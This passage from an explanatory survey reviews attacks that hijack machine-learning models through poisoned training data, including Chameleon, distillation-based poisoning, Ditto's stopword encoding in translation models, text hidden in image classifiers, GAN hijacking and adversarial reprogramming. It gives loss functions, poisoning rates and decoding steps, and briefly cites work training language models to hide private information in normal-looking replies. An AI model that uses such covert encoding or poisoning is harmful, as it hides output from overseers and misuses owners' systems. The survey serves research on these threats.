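| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 56.8% or 58.6% | 86.8% |

The first two rows use Chameleon and the last two use Adverse Chameleon. One sentence in the paper's evaluation swaps the hidden-task figures of the last two rows, but the conclusion and the tests of poisoning rates give 73.7% for faces hidden in CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 hidden in faces, the introduction gives 58.6% and the evaluation gives 56.8%. The published conference version has the same errors.

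The harder cases are easier to judge against clean models trained only on the hidden task. A network trained only on faces gets 80.4% of them right, so a hidden face task at 73.7% reaches more than nine tenths of that accuracy. The attack is much weaker by this measure in the reverse case, where CIFAR-10 is the hidden task. A dedicated network gets 89.7% on CIFAR-10, and undisguised pictures come close to that, but disguising them lowers accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

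Hiding faces in CIFAR-10 also lowers accuracy on the original task by 3.8 points, compared with half a point for digits. An owner with a good record of earlier models might notice the larger drop. The face classifier, however, improved at its original task in both experiments. Salem and colleagues think the extra data acted as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training pictures too closely.

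The hijacked models fail on undisguised portraits, as they do on undisguised digits. The CIFAR-10 model classifies less than 20% of plain portraits correctly. The network has evidently learned to recognize the patterns that the Camouflager produces, not ordinary digits. The attacker therefore has to run the Camouflager on their own computer before each query.

To measure how well the disguise worked, Salem and colleagues calculated the average distance between each poisoned picture and the nearest real one. For digits hidden in CIFAR-10, the disguise reduced this average from 0.93 to 0.51, or by 45%. They report 82%, which is how much larger 0.93 is than 0.51. For digits hidden among portraits, the average fell from 1.2 to 0.77. Salem and colleagues list the blends' remaining visible flaws as a limitation, and suggest giving the visual loss more weight or adding a network that penalises unnatural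 pictures.

Besides ResNet18, the attack works on two other common image networks, GoogLeNet and VGG16. On both, hidden-task accuracy was above 99% for digits and above 70% for faces, and utility was within one point of a clean model's.

The choice of feature extractor seems to matter more. When Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, another small image network, accuracy fell to 80.7% on digits and 60.5% on faces. The extractor may not explain the whole drop, though, because the training probably differed too. The hijacked models in this test scored 95.2% and 92.8% on CIFAR-10, well above the clean model in the main experiments, perhaps because they had already learned from other photographs.

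The rebuilt attacks in *CAMH*, which used 20,000 disguised pictures, failed to hide a house-number task in a classifier for handwritten digits, but did better at hiding a handwritten-digit task in a classifier for house numbers. This is probably because a detailed street photograph can disguise another picture better than a handwritten digit can, since the digit's plain background leaves little room to hide colours and textures.

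### Ten digits in an eight-class model

The second row of the table is puzzling. The face classifier has eight classes, but it supposedly classified ten digits with 99.5% accuracy. Each digit needs its own class, so the model could identify at most eight of them. The ten digits are about equally common in the test data, so its accuracy could be at most roughly 80%.

Salem and colleagues don't explain this. They may have used only eight digits, but they describe the 10% accuracy on plain digits as random guessing for both classifiers, which suggests that the test included all ten. Perhaps the network had at least ten outputs and the face task used only eight of them.

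The two extra outputs would be a problem in a real attack, because an attacker who can only add training examples would have to submit pictures under two labels that aren't on the owner's list, and many training programs would reject them or stop with an error. The experiment is good evidence that a portrait can hide a digit, but not that an attacker can use more classes than the owner's classifier has.

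The code could settle the question, but in May 2024 the GitHub repository linked in the paper, AhmedSalem2's *Model Hijacking*, contained only a notice that the code would be released soon.

### How much of the training data is poison

Adding 40,000 poisoned pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures gives a poisoning rate of 44%. The face classifier had 40,000 ordinary training portraits, so poisoned pictures made up half of its data. An attacker would have to supply about as many pictures as all the honest contributors together, and an owner who received that many from one source would have good reason to inspect them.

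The CIFAR-10 model read digits just as well with far fewer poisoned pictures (10,000, a rate of 17%), and even fewer might have been enough. The face task needed more, since accuracy on it fell from 73.7% to 63.2% with 20,000 poisoned pictures, a rate of 28%, while utility rose slightly, from 85.9% to 86.7%. A serious attacker would probably need a rate above 17%, because the tasks that would make hijacking worthwhile, such as recognising particular people, are more like the face task than the digit task.

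The attacker also needs cover pictures. Salem and colleagues took theirs from the victim's own dataset, although they argue that similar-looking pictures from elsewhere would do. They varied the number of covers for the face task:

| Cover pictures | Hidden-task accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.7% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 60.5% | 87.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.7% | 85.9% |
| 10,000 | 65.8% | 87.4% |

A hundred cover images are enough for the model to perform the hidden task with moderate accuracy, so needing access to the owner's data isn't a major obstacle. The decline at 10,000 is harder to explain, though some of the difference could be chance because the paper gives only one figure for each setting.

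Reusing covers creates another weakness. If the attacker makes 40,000 blends from 1,000 covers, each cover appears in about 40 of them. The owner's dataset would then contain groups of near-identical photographs with many different labels. Some owners already clean their data with software that searches for near-duplicates, and it might find these groups.

### More answers than classes

A hidden task in Chameleon can't have more classes than the original task. Salem and colleagues tried to get around this limit by querying the model twice. To recognise one of 26 letters, the attacker first sends the disguised letter and reads its group from the label. The attacker then adds a square in that group's colour to the corner of the picture and sends it again, and the second label identifies the letter within the group.

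To teach the model both steps, the attacker adds disguised letters without a square, labelled by group, and disguised letters with a square, labelled by letter. The square is a trigger that switches the model from one hidden task to the other.

The group tested the scheme with digits hidden in CIFAR-10. Utility hardly changed, but hidden-task accuracy fell from 99% with a single query to below 30%. Ten digits fit into ten classes without grouping, so the hidden task was no harder than before, and the loss must come from the two-step method. If both steps were equally reliable and their errors independent, each would be right less than 55% of the time, because 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30. *CAMH* avoids the limit with a single query, but its attacker has to control the training and see the logits.

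### Compressing the poison to fifty pictures per class

Osmosis Distillation, which Shi and colleagues published in March 2026, reduces the number of poisoned pictures by combining model hijacking with dataset distillation. Dataset distillation condenses a large dataset into a small synthetic one that can train a network nearly as well. In *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) condensed ImageNet-1K, a very large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, to ten pictures per class in seven minutes. ResNet-18 trained on these pictures reached 42% accuracy, twice that of the best earlier method.

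Osmosis Distillation starts by blending covers and hidden pictures, much as Chameleon does. Its blending network, the Transporter, also has two encoders and a decoder, and minimises

λ_v‖x_c − x_o‖ + λ_s‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖.

The attacker uses λ_v and λ_s, the weights on the loss's two terms, to set how much the look of the cover matters relative to the content of the hidden picture.

The attacker then condenses the blends in three steps: patch selection, soft labeling and trajectory matching. The first two come from Sun and colleagues' method, and the third comes from earlier work on distillation.

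**Patch selection.** The attacker cuts each blend into patches and scores each patch by how confidently a network already trained on the classes recognises its class. The attacker keeps the best patch from each blend and joins four of them into a new picture. Four worked best in Shi and colleagues' tests. A single patch contains too little information, and 25 patches in a picture 224 pixels wide are each only about 44 pixels across, too small to show whole objects.

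A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% spread over the others. It can therefore teach a network much more than an ordinary label, which names only one class. *Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* (2024) criticises Sun and colleagues' method for repeatedly using a trained model to produce new soft labels while the next network learns, because much of the knowledge then comes from that model and not from the condensed pictures. In a poisoned dataset, the attacker chooses the labels as well as the pictures.

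**Trajectory matching.** The attacker adjusts the small dataset so that training on it changes a network's weights in nearly the same way as training on all the blends. Let θ*_t be the weights after t steps of training on the full set, and θ*_{t+g} the weights g steps later. A second network starts from θ*_t and trains for i steps on the small set, which brings it to θ̂_{t+i}. The attacker minimises

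‖θ̂_{t+i} − θ*_{t+g}‖² / ‖θ*_t − θ*_{t+g}‖²,

where the double bars now stand for ordinary straight-line length, not the L1 distance. The top of the fraction measures how far the second network ends from the target, and the bottom measures how far it had to go. If the full set moved the weights a distance of 10 and the second network ends 5 short, the loss is 25/100, or 0.25. A loss of zero would mean that the small set had exactly the same effect as the full one. When Shi and colleagues left this step out, hidden-task accuracy fell considerably and utility stayed about the same.

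The attack also seems to avoid Chameleon's problem with contradictory labels. In Shi and colleagues' step-by-step listing, the label mapping apparently determines which hidden pictures go with which covers. For example, a photograph of a cat would get a hidden 3, so that the label "cat" is right for both tasks and the classifier can learn both from one picture.

### Results with distilled data

With 50 images per class, the classifier was more than 96% accurate on the hidden task in every pair of 10-class tasks. With 25 per class, it was still more than 84% accurate. For tasks with 100 classes, accuracy with 50 images per class was above 64%. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower figure to distillation generally working poorly with so many classes.

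An attacker who publishes a dataset can't know which network people will train on it. This could be a serious obstacle, because Sun and colleagues note that data made by trajectory matching often suits only the type of network used to create it. Shi and colleagues created a dataset with ResNet-18 and trained four different networks on it, with CIFAR-10 as the original task and handwritten digits as the hidden one:

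| Victim's network | Original task | Hidden task |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.8% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.7% | 97.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 63.9% | 95.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.4% | 97.1% |

The hidden task carries over to all of them with little loss. On the original task, Shi and colleagues report that utility stays within 1.52 points of a clean model, but they trained the clean model on fifty distilled pictures per class too. In *CAMH*, an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the full dataset gets 88.2% on CIFAR-10, about 20 points more than the hijacked one. The poison doesn't cause that gap, but few owners would deploy such a weak classifier if they could train a better one.

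Some hidden-task results are surprisingly good. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues randomly split 200 ImageNet classes into two halves and used one half for each task, so the tasks should have been about equally hard. Yet the hijacked models scored between 60% and 70% on the hidden task and only 50% to 57% on the original one. In another experiment, a CIFAR-100 classifier performed CIFAR-10 as its hidden task with over 97% accuracy, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 as an original task stays below 70% with the same number of pictures per class.

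Shi and colleagues don't explain why the hidden task should be the easier one. If they ran the test pictures through the Transporter first, it may have done part of the recognition. If they also chose test covers to match the correct answers, as they seem to do in training, the covers would have revealed the answers. A real attacker couldn't choose covers this way, because they wouldn't know the answers. Until someone repeats these experiments with randomly chosen covers, the highest figures deserve some caution.

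They also found that hiding CIFAR-10 in CIFAR-100 worked slightly better than hiding house numbers in CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the first pair being more similar. But Salem and colleagues had found that similar datasets make hijacking harder. Matching labels could explain the difference, since the cover and the hidden picture no longer point to different labels.

### A victim who trains on the attacker's data

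Fifty pictures per class is 500 for a ten-class task, one twentieth of the smallest number Salem and colleagues tried. But Chameleon's attacker adds pictures to a dataset the owner has collected, while Shi and colleagues' victim trains only on the attacker's dataset, in which every picture is poisoned.

The assumption has some basis, because people do share distilled datasets on platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. But the attacker still has to persuade people to choose their dataset, and the resulting model has to be useful enough for somebody to put it online, where the attacker can query it.

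Some victims would mix in real pictures. Shi and colleagues tested mixtures with 1% to 90% real data. Hidden-task accuracy fell only slightly up to 50% but dropped sharply above 70%, and the original task improved much only above 70%. They argue that people who use distilled data normally add only a little real data, so the attack would survive. But a victim who wants a better classifier has a strong reason to add more, which would also weaken the hidden task. If the proportions are shares of the mixed dataset, reaching 70% would take fewer than 1,200 real pictures alongside the 500 poisoned ones.

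An attacker may be able to poison someone else's dataset instead of creating a popular one. *Dark Distillation* (2025) describes an attacker who intercepts a distilled dataset, adds a backdoor and passes it on to users. The attacker never sees the original data, but reconstructs typical examples of each class from a model trained on the distilled images. This method plants backdoors rather than whole hidden tasks, but it means that a dataset from a trustworthy author can be dangerous if the copy comes from somewhere else.

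## How can a hidden task use a different kind of data or output from the original one?

In the attacks described so far, both tasks use images, and the attacker reads the hidden answer from a class label or its scores. A translation model takes in text and returns a sentence, so it has no classes to pair with hidden answers. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues get around this with an attack called Ditto.

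The Ditto attack makes a translation or summarisation model classify text and hide the class in its choice of common words. Most sentences have several acceptable translations, which often differ only in small words such as "this" and "that". If the model uses more words from one group when it translates a positive film review and more from another when it translates a negative one, an attacker who knows the groups can tell whether the review was positive or negative.

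### Rewording the training data

The attacker starts with labelled texts for the hidden task, such as sentences from film reviews marked as positive or negative, and leaves the texts unchanged. The attacker then gets an ordinary translation of each text from a public service that does the original task, such as Google Translate, and rewords the translation so that it encodes the label.

The code consists of stopwords, the very common words of a language. The attacker divides them into one set per label. The German list that Si and colleagues used has 232 stopwords, so a hidden task with two labels has 116 for each. Nearly every sentence contains several stopwords, so a few more attract little attention.

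A masked language model, which is a network that fills in blanks in a sentence, suggests the changes. The attacker's program blanks out each word in turn, or opens a blank between two words, and tries the suggestions. It gives each new version y of the translation the score

S(y) = similarity(y, y₀) + (words in y from the label's set) / (all words in y),

where y₀ is the ordinary translation. The similarity compares the network's internal representations of the two sentences and equals 1 when they are identical. The program keeps the version with the highest score and starts another round. Si and colleagues used five rounds for short sentences from film reviews and 25 for full-length reviews.

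An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the victim translates French into English and the attacker uses only ten words:

| Label | Word set |
|---|---|
| Positive | a, and, its, this, was |
| Negative | but, is, that, the, with |

A public translator turns a negative French review into "This film was slow and its plot was a mess." Six of the ten words belong to the positive set and none to the negative set. The program rewords it as "The film is slow, with a plot that is a mess", in which five of the eleven words belong to the negative set. The second part of the score rises from 0 to 5/11, or about 0.45. If the similarity falls from 1 to 0.9, the total still rises from 1 to 1.35, so the program keeps the new version. The attacker adds the French review and the reworded translation to the owner's training data.

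### Reading the label back

Once the model is in service, the attacker sends it a new review, again unchanged, and counts the stopwords in the translation. Rare ones count for slightly more. The weight of a stopword w is

F(w) = 1 − (occurrences of w) / (occurrences of all stopwords),

with both counts taken from the ordinary translations. The attacker adds up the weights for each set, and the set with the higher total gives the label.

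Suppose the hijacked translator returns "A good cast was wasted with that script", which has two words from each set. If "a" makes up 15% of all stopwords, "was" 8%, "with" 5% and "that" 6%, the positive set gets 0.85 + 0.92 = 1.77 and the negative set gets 0.95 + 0.94 = 1.89, so the attacker reads the hidden label as "negative". Since no word makes up a large share of all stopwords, the weights stay close to 1 and mostly break ties.

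Ditto uses no trigger, so the model has to recognise from the text itself when to use the code. Si and colleagues tested this by planting two sentiment tasks in one model, one for sentences from film reviews and one for full-length reviews. They swapped the codes, so that the words for "positive" in one task meant "negative" in the other. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points compared with using the same code for both. When both tasks used the same collection of reviews, the swapped codes cancelled out and accuracy dropped to 49.3%, no better than guessing, so the model evidently links each code to a kind of text.

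As a result, anyone who translates a film review gets the coded wording. They can't read the label without the word sets, but they may notice that the translation is clumsy. This is less likely to happen with Chameleon, because its hidden task responds only to disguised pictures.

### Results for translation, summaries and open-ended text

These experiments used BART, a medium-sized text model, trained to translate English into German. The table compares each hijacked model with a clean model on the original task and with a dedicated classifier on the hidden task.

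| Original task | Hidden task | Clean model, original task | Hijacked model, original task | Hidden-task accuracy | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sentiment of film-review sentences (2 labels) | 28.47 | 28.16 | 84.63% | 94.38% |
| Translation | Sentiment of tweets (3 labels) | 28.47 | 28.52 | 55.34% | 69.14% |
| Translation | Topic of news articles (4 labels) | 28.47 | 29.01 | 93.30% | 95.10% |
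| Translation | Whether a passage answers a question (2 labels) | 28.47 | 28.79 | 82.26% | 92.00% |
| Summarisation | Sentiment of film-review sentences (2 labels) | 40.39 | 40.47 | 89.68% | 94.38% |
| Summarisation | Sentiment of full-length film reviews (2 labels) | 40.39 | 40.40 | 92.66% | 95.49% |
| Language modelling | Sentiment of film-review sentences (2 labels) | 12.66 | 14.05 | 67.48% | 94.38% |

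BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one, on a scale up to 100. ROUGE-1 scores summaries in a similar way, using single words. Perplexity measures language modelling and is lower when a model predicts text better.

Hijacking hardly affects the quality of translations and summaries. The hijacked model is usually less accurate on the hidden task than a dedicated classifier, though using a larger translation model removed most of the difference on film-review sentences, with 92.20% accuracy.

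A translated sentence could in principle carry far more information than a class label, because it involves so many choices of words. Ditto uses very little of this capacity. By the formula for noisy answers given earlier, a film-review label read correctly 84.63% of the time carries about 0.4 bits, and a news-topic label carries about 1.5 bits.

The attack works much less well on language modelling, where the model continues a text instead of converting it. The test used GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further on news articles. Si and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that a continuation doesn't have to follow its input as closely as a translation does, so the model is less likely to produce the coded words. In one example, GPT-2 continues a remark about a film's laboured gags with a Supreme Court ruling from 1998. The researchers also reworded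 only the first ten words of each continuation, compared with 30 in summaries, because rewording more took more computing time and didn't improve accuracy.

The same group also hijacked a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. Because this model has class labels, they could pair two of the topics with "positive" and "negative" and skip the rewording. The hidden task reached 91.28%, about one point below a dedicated model. But an owner who looked through the data would find film reviews labeled with news topics.

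### Accuracy against natural wording

More rounds of rewording make the code easier to read and the text less natural. This table shows the effect for film-review sentences hidden in the translator:

| Rounds | Words changed in the poisoned translations | Hidden-task accuracy | Similarity of the model's output to Google Translate's (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.31% | 52.98% | 41.88 |
| 3 | 49.17% | 74.20% | 35.83 |
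| 5 | 54.74% | 84.63% | 28.34 |
| 7 | 55.73% | 88.88% | 21.68 |
| 10 | 55.12% | 88.76% | 14.88 |

The last column covers only film reviews. Ordinary translations stay about equally good throughout, so a validation test wouldn't show any change.

A clean model scores 28.41 on the film reviews, almost the same as the hijacked model after five rounds, and Si and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is well hidden. But this comparison makes the attack look better than it is. The poisoned data are reworded Google translations, so they also train the model to imitate Google Translate, which probably explains why a lightly poisoned model scores 41.88. After five rounds, the score is more than 13 points lower than that.

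The poisoned text can be visibly odd. In one summary of a film, "his future wife, who becomes his slave" turned into "his then wife, whom becomes an slave". Si and colleagues argue that owners wouldn't be alarmed, because text collected from the web is full of grammatical mistakes. That is reasonable for scraped data, but a firm that pays professional translators would have more reason to notice the mistakes.

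The size of the word sets matters less than the number of rounds. Fifty words per label gave 87.16% accuracy and ten gave 85.89%. With a single word per label, accuracy fell to chance, because the most common stopwords already appear in most sentences. Nouns and verbs also work as code words, with 77.64% accuracy for nouns and 82.68% for verbs.

### How much text the attacker has to supply

For the film-review task, the attacker added 63,450 examples to about 4.5 million ordinary sentence pairs, a poisoning rate of about 1.4%. The paper gives the rate as 0.0139%, which is a hundred times too low, apparently because of a percent sign added after the fraction 0.0139.

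Even the correct rate is far below the 17% or more in the Chameleon experiments because the owner's dataset is so large. The attacker still has to supply more examples than the 40,000 disguised pictures in Chameleon's main experiments. With half as many examples, accuracy fell from 84.63% to 75.80%, and with a tenth, to 52.87%, barely above chance. Someone who publishes text online and waits for web crawlers to collect it might supply tens of thousands of examples, but the attack would work only if the owner also paired them with the attacker's translations.

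One translation model can also learn several hidden tasks. When Si and colleagues planted film-review sentiment, tweet sentiment and news topic classification together, accuracy on each task was within two percentage points of the accuracy when it was planted alone, and slightly higher for the two sentiment tasks. They report a poisoning rate of under 1%, but the three datasets contain 229,065 examples, about 4.8% of the combined training data.

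### Restaurant reviews hidden in photographs

Ditto's original and hidden tasks both take text as input but produce different kinds of output. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) made an image classifier perform a text task, which requires first converting each sentence into an image.

Their Blender works like Chameleon's Camouflager with a language model in front. BERT, a widely used language model, turns the sentence into lists of numbers, and a small network called the adapter reshapes them into something like an image, which the Blender mixes with a cover photograph. Write s for the sentence, x_c for the cover and x_f for the blended picture. The attacker trains the Blender to minimise

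‖x_f − x_c‖² + ‖R(A(B(s))) − F(x_f)‖².

The two terms serve the same purposes as Chameleon's visual and semantic losses. B is BERT, A is the adapter and F is the image feature extractor. Chameleon could run F on both the blend and the hidden picture, but here the hidden input is a sentence, which F cannot process. The text features and the image features also differ in length, so an extra layer, R, converts one to the size of the other. The attacker needs F and R only while training the Blender.

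Zhang and colleagues hid two text tasks, each with five labels, in image classifiers. One task was predicting the star rating, from one to five, of reviews on Yelp, a site for rating businesses. The other was sorting Chinese news from Sogou into categories such as sport and finance. The classifiers were for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and the larger photographs in STL-10.

| Original task | Yelp stars, hidden-task accuracy | Sogou news, hidden-task accuracy | Utility with Yelp | Utility with Sogou |
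|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 65% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| STL-10 | 65% | 95% | 93% | 92% |

Utility was within two points of a clean model's in every case. Yelp accuracy is low because neighbouring star ratings are hard to tell apart, and a dedicated text classifier scores only one to four points higher.

The attack used 5,000 blended pictures for each task. They made up 7.7% of the training data for digits and 9.1% for CIFAR-10, but half of the data for STL-10, which has only 5,000 training pictures of its own. When only 2,500 blended pictures were added to CIFAR-10, accuracy on Yelp fell below 60%. Using more than 5,000 did not improve it.

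All 5,000 blends came from 100 covers and, as in Chameleon, the labels often contradict what the cover shows. To make the mismatch less obvious, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing covers that a trained classifier gets wrong with high confidence, then picking by hand those that a person would also find hard to label.

Using the adapter's output directly, without the covers, kept hidden-task accuracy almost as high for digits and CIFAR-10. But the pictures looked like random noise, and utility on STL-10 fell to 46% with Yelp and 33% with Sogou.

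### Who does the reading?

Zhang and colleagues argue that text tasks make parasitic computing more serious because language models are expensive to train. But their attacker still has to run a language model for every query, and before the attack they trained BERT further on the hidden task's own data. With one more small layer, a BERT model trained this way could give the star rating itself, so the attacker would save very little by sending the picture to someone else's classifier.

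It is less clear how much of the hidden task the victim's network performs. Hidden-task accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers skipped BERT's extra training, even with more poisoned pictures, which suggests that BERT performs much of the task. A test on a simple network that scored only 53% on its original task suggests the same. Zhang and colleagues expected this network to have no spare capacity and were surprised that the hidden task still worked well. A weak network could still perform the hidden task if the picture already contained something close to the answer.

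Other results suggest the opposite. A Blender trained on Yelp reviews hid Sogou news with 93% accuracy, almost as well as one made for the purpose. It's unclear from the paper whether BERT had extra training on Sogou in that test. If it didn't, the victim's network must have learned to sort the news itself.

An attacker could still use the attack to frame the model's owner, since the incriminating answer comes from the owner's model wherever most of the computing happens. Zhang and colleagues leave the reverse case, an image task hidden in a text model, to future work. They expect it to be much harder because an attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word.

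### A face generator with other pictures inside

Chu, Liu and colleagues extended hijacking in *Neeko* (2025) to generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn to turn random numbers into new pictures resembling their training data. The attacker wants the same network to also produce a second kind of picture. One worry is that a generator of ordinary faces could secretly produce pornography, although the experiments used cartoon faces and handwritten digits.

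Neeko uses images that change when somebody shrinks them. Chameleon's method wouldn't work here because it hides features that only a network can detect, and the attacker needs a picture that people can see. The simplest way to shrink a picture from 256 pixels wide to 32 is to keep one pixel from each eight-by-eight block. If the attacker alters only those pixels, one in 64, the full-size picture still looks like a face, but the small version can be a cartoon.

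Earlier research had shown how to calculate the smallest alteration that makes one picture turn into another when reduced in size, but preparing 36,000 pictures this way took about 83 hours. Chu and colleagues trained a network, the Disguiser, that could prepare them in less than two hours, after up to five hours of training. They mixed the altered pictures into the GAN's training data at a poisoning rate of 30%. About 30% of the faces the trained GAN produced turned into a hidden picture when reduced in size, and the rest were ordinary.

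The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the quality of generated pictures by comparing their statistics with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. Hiding digits in a generator of celebrity faces raised its FID from 3.63 to 4.99, a small loss of quality. Hiding cartoon faces in a generator of chest X-rays worked much less well, with an FID above 20 for the X-rays and almost 70 for the cartoons.

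In the basic attack, the hijacked GAN produces the two kinds of picture at random, and the attacker shrinks the results to see which ones are useful. An attacker who can choose the random numbers fed to the GAN has more control. Chu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which numbers lead to hidden pictures. Other users receive the altered pictures too, and anyone who shrinks one to exactly the right size by the right method would see the hidden picture. A stronger version of the attack replaces shrinking with a private decoder network. Its hidden pictures survive mirroring and small shifts, which destroy them in the basic version, but the visible faces are somewhat worse.

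### Few attacks on larger models

There is still little research on planting whole hidden tasks in larger generative models. Shi and colleagues' 2026 summary of earlier hijacking research credited only one paper with extending hijacking to text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) cites only Neeko for hidden secondary tasks in image generators. Chu and colleagues think their method would also work on diffusion models, the type behind most current image generators, because it changes only the training pictures, but they didn't test this.

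The closest work on diffusion models targets the small add-ons that people share to give an image generator a new style or character. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built add-ons that work as advertised but also make the generator produce harmful pictures when a prompt contains a secret key. The hidden function still worked when users merged the add-on with others. This hijacking is narrower than Neeko's because the generator still turns prompts into pictures, though the key makes it produce ones that the owner wouldn't allow.

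An attacker has less reason to plant a task like Ditto's in a large language model, because a general chatbot will sort reviews or news articles for anyone who asks. A hidden task is worthwhile only if the model would refuse to do it openly or if the output has to stay secret. *TrojanStego* (2025) gives an example of secret output, in which language models are trained to hide private information in normal-looking replies.

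For models that take both pictures and text, "hijacking" can also mean attacks that change only the input. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), a specially altered photograph made unmodified models answer "Zoo" when the user asked how many plants were in the scene.

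## Can a model be repurposed without altering it?

An attacker can sometimes use an unaltered model for a hidden task, either by designing inputs that make the model do the task or by working out the hidden answer from its ordinary outputs. These methods also matter for judging poisoning attacks, because planting a task is only worthwhile if a clean model can't already do it.

### A pattern that turns an image classifier into a counter

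In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six image classifiers count squares without altering the networks, which had been trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The attacker puts a small picture containing one to ten white squares in the middle of a larger image and fills the border with a coloured pattern, called the adversarial program, which is the same for every picture.

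The label mapping works as it does in a poisoned classifier. The first ten ImageNet classes stand for one to ten squares, so "tench" means one square, "goldfish" means two and "ostrich" means ten.

To find the pattern, the attacker runs something like ordinary training, but adjusts the border's pixels and leaves the network's weights fixed. Write X for the image with a blank border, P for the pattern, y for the number of squares and c(y) for the class that stands for it. The attacker minimises

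−log p(c(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖², with P = tanh(W) in the border and zero in the middle.

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the right class. W holds the adjustable numbers, which the tanh function squeezes into the pixel range of −1 to 1. The second term keeps the numbers in W small so that the pattern doesn't fit the training pictures too closely. The full image is 299 pixels wide and the middle is 36 pixels wide, which leaves about 264,000 numbers to adjust.

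The group repeated this with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in the middle:

| Hidden task | Lowest accuracy among the six networks | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits with scrambled pixels | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% | 69.1% |

In the third row, the attacker scrambles the pixels of every digit in the same way, leaving no recognisable shape. Accuracy stays about the same, so the attack doesn't depend on the digits looking like anything in ImageNet.

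This attack works only because neural networks are nonlinear. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the border would contribute the same amount to the total for every picture. That fixed amount could make the model favour one class, but it couldn't change how the model treats the squares.

Once the attacker has the pattern, they only have to add the border, send the image and look up the returned class for each query, while the host's computer does nearly all the computation. This is a purer case of parasitic computing than the text tasks in *Vera Verto*, where the attacker has to run a language model for every query. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use an online photo service to solve captchas, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and then open spam accounts.

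However, their attacker needs a copy of the model's weights to calculate how each pixel should change. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) note in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* that later researchers managed without the weights by querying the model repeatedly and observing how its predictions changed.

### When reprogramming succeeds

Zheng and colleagues began with a failure. They tried to make a small network that reads handwritten Chinese digits read Arabic ones, expecting this to be easy because the tasks are so similar. It got only 19.1% right. They then tested 14 combinations of network, original task and hidden task:

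| Original task | Hidden task | Accuracy with AlexNet, a large network | Accuracy with the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% | not tested |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | 90.1% | not tested |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | not tested |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Similarity between the original and hidden tasks evidently doesn't help. Reprogramming worked best when the hidden task was simple and the network was large and trained on a large, varied dataset.

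Their explanation is that one pattern has to serve every picture. For each hidden-task picture, a gradient gives the direction in which the border's pixels should change. If the gradients point in conflicting directions, they cancel out and no single pattern suits all the pictures. Zheng and colleagues measure this with

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁),

where gᵢ is the gradient for picture i, g is the average of all the gradients, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a list. Take two pictures with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (1, 1), with a total of 2, and the individual totals are 4 and 2, which average 3. So r is 2/3, because part of the first number cancelled out.

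Across the 14 combinations, r had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy when measured after the attacker had trained the pattern, but no significant correlation when measured beforehand. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the correlation after training is unsurprising and that it's unclear how anyone could use it to predict success.

Englert and Lazić also challenge the belief that a network needs training before an attacker can reprogram it. Elsayed and colleagues had tried six networks with random weights, and only one read digits well. Zheng and colleagues had no success with random weights. Englert and Lazić traced much of the problem to batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing. Englert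 and Lazić set the averages by running 50 images of random noise through each network, then kept the network fixed.

They also blended each digit faintly into a full-size pattern instead of framing it. With the digit making up about 4.6% of the blend, five untrained networks classified 89% to 92% of digits correctly, and a sixth classified 72% correctly. For a simple type of two-layer network, they proved that random weights can allow accuracy as close to 100% as desired on certain artificial tasks, and that long training on some datasets can make reprogramming fail.

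A network with random weights has learned nothing about images, so any information about digits must have come from training the pattern, although the network still does the computing. A successful attack on a trained model therefore doesn't prove that the model had already learned the hidden task.

### Hijacking a shared model with honest updates

Participants in federated learning regularly receive a copy of the shared model, so an attacker who joins has the weights needed for reprogramming. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* presents HijackFL, in which the attacker sends only honest updates and uses their copy to prepare inputs for the finished model.

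HijackFL uses a separate perturbation, or "cloak", for each class of the hidden task. Suppose the shared model classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and the attacker wants it to classify digits. The attacker pairs each digit with a photograph class, such as 3 with "cat". To create a target for that digit's cloak, they start with an image of random noise and adjust it until their copy of the model classifies it as a cat with at least 99% confidence. The target is the set of features that the model computes for this image just before its final layer, called the anchor features for "cat".

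The attacker then looks for a pattern that, when blended half and half with pictures of 3, gives them the same features. This isn't enough, because the pattern could overwhelm the digit and make everything look like a cat. A 7 blended with the pattern for 3 would then also return "cat", and the attacker couldn't tell it from a 3.

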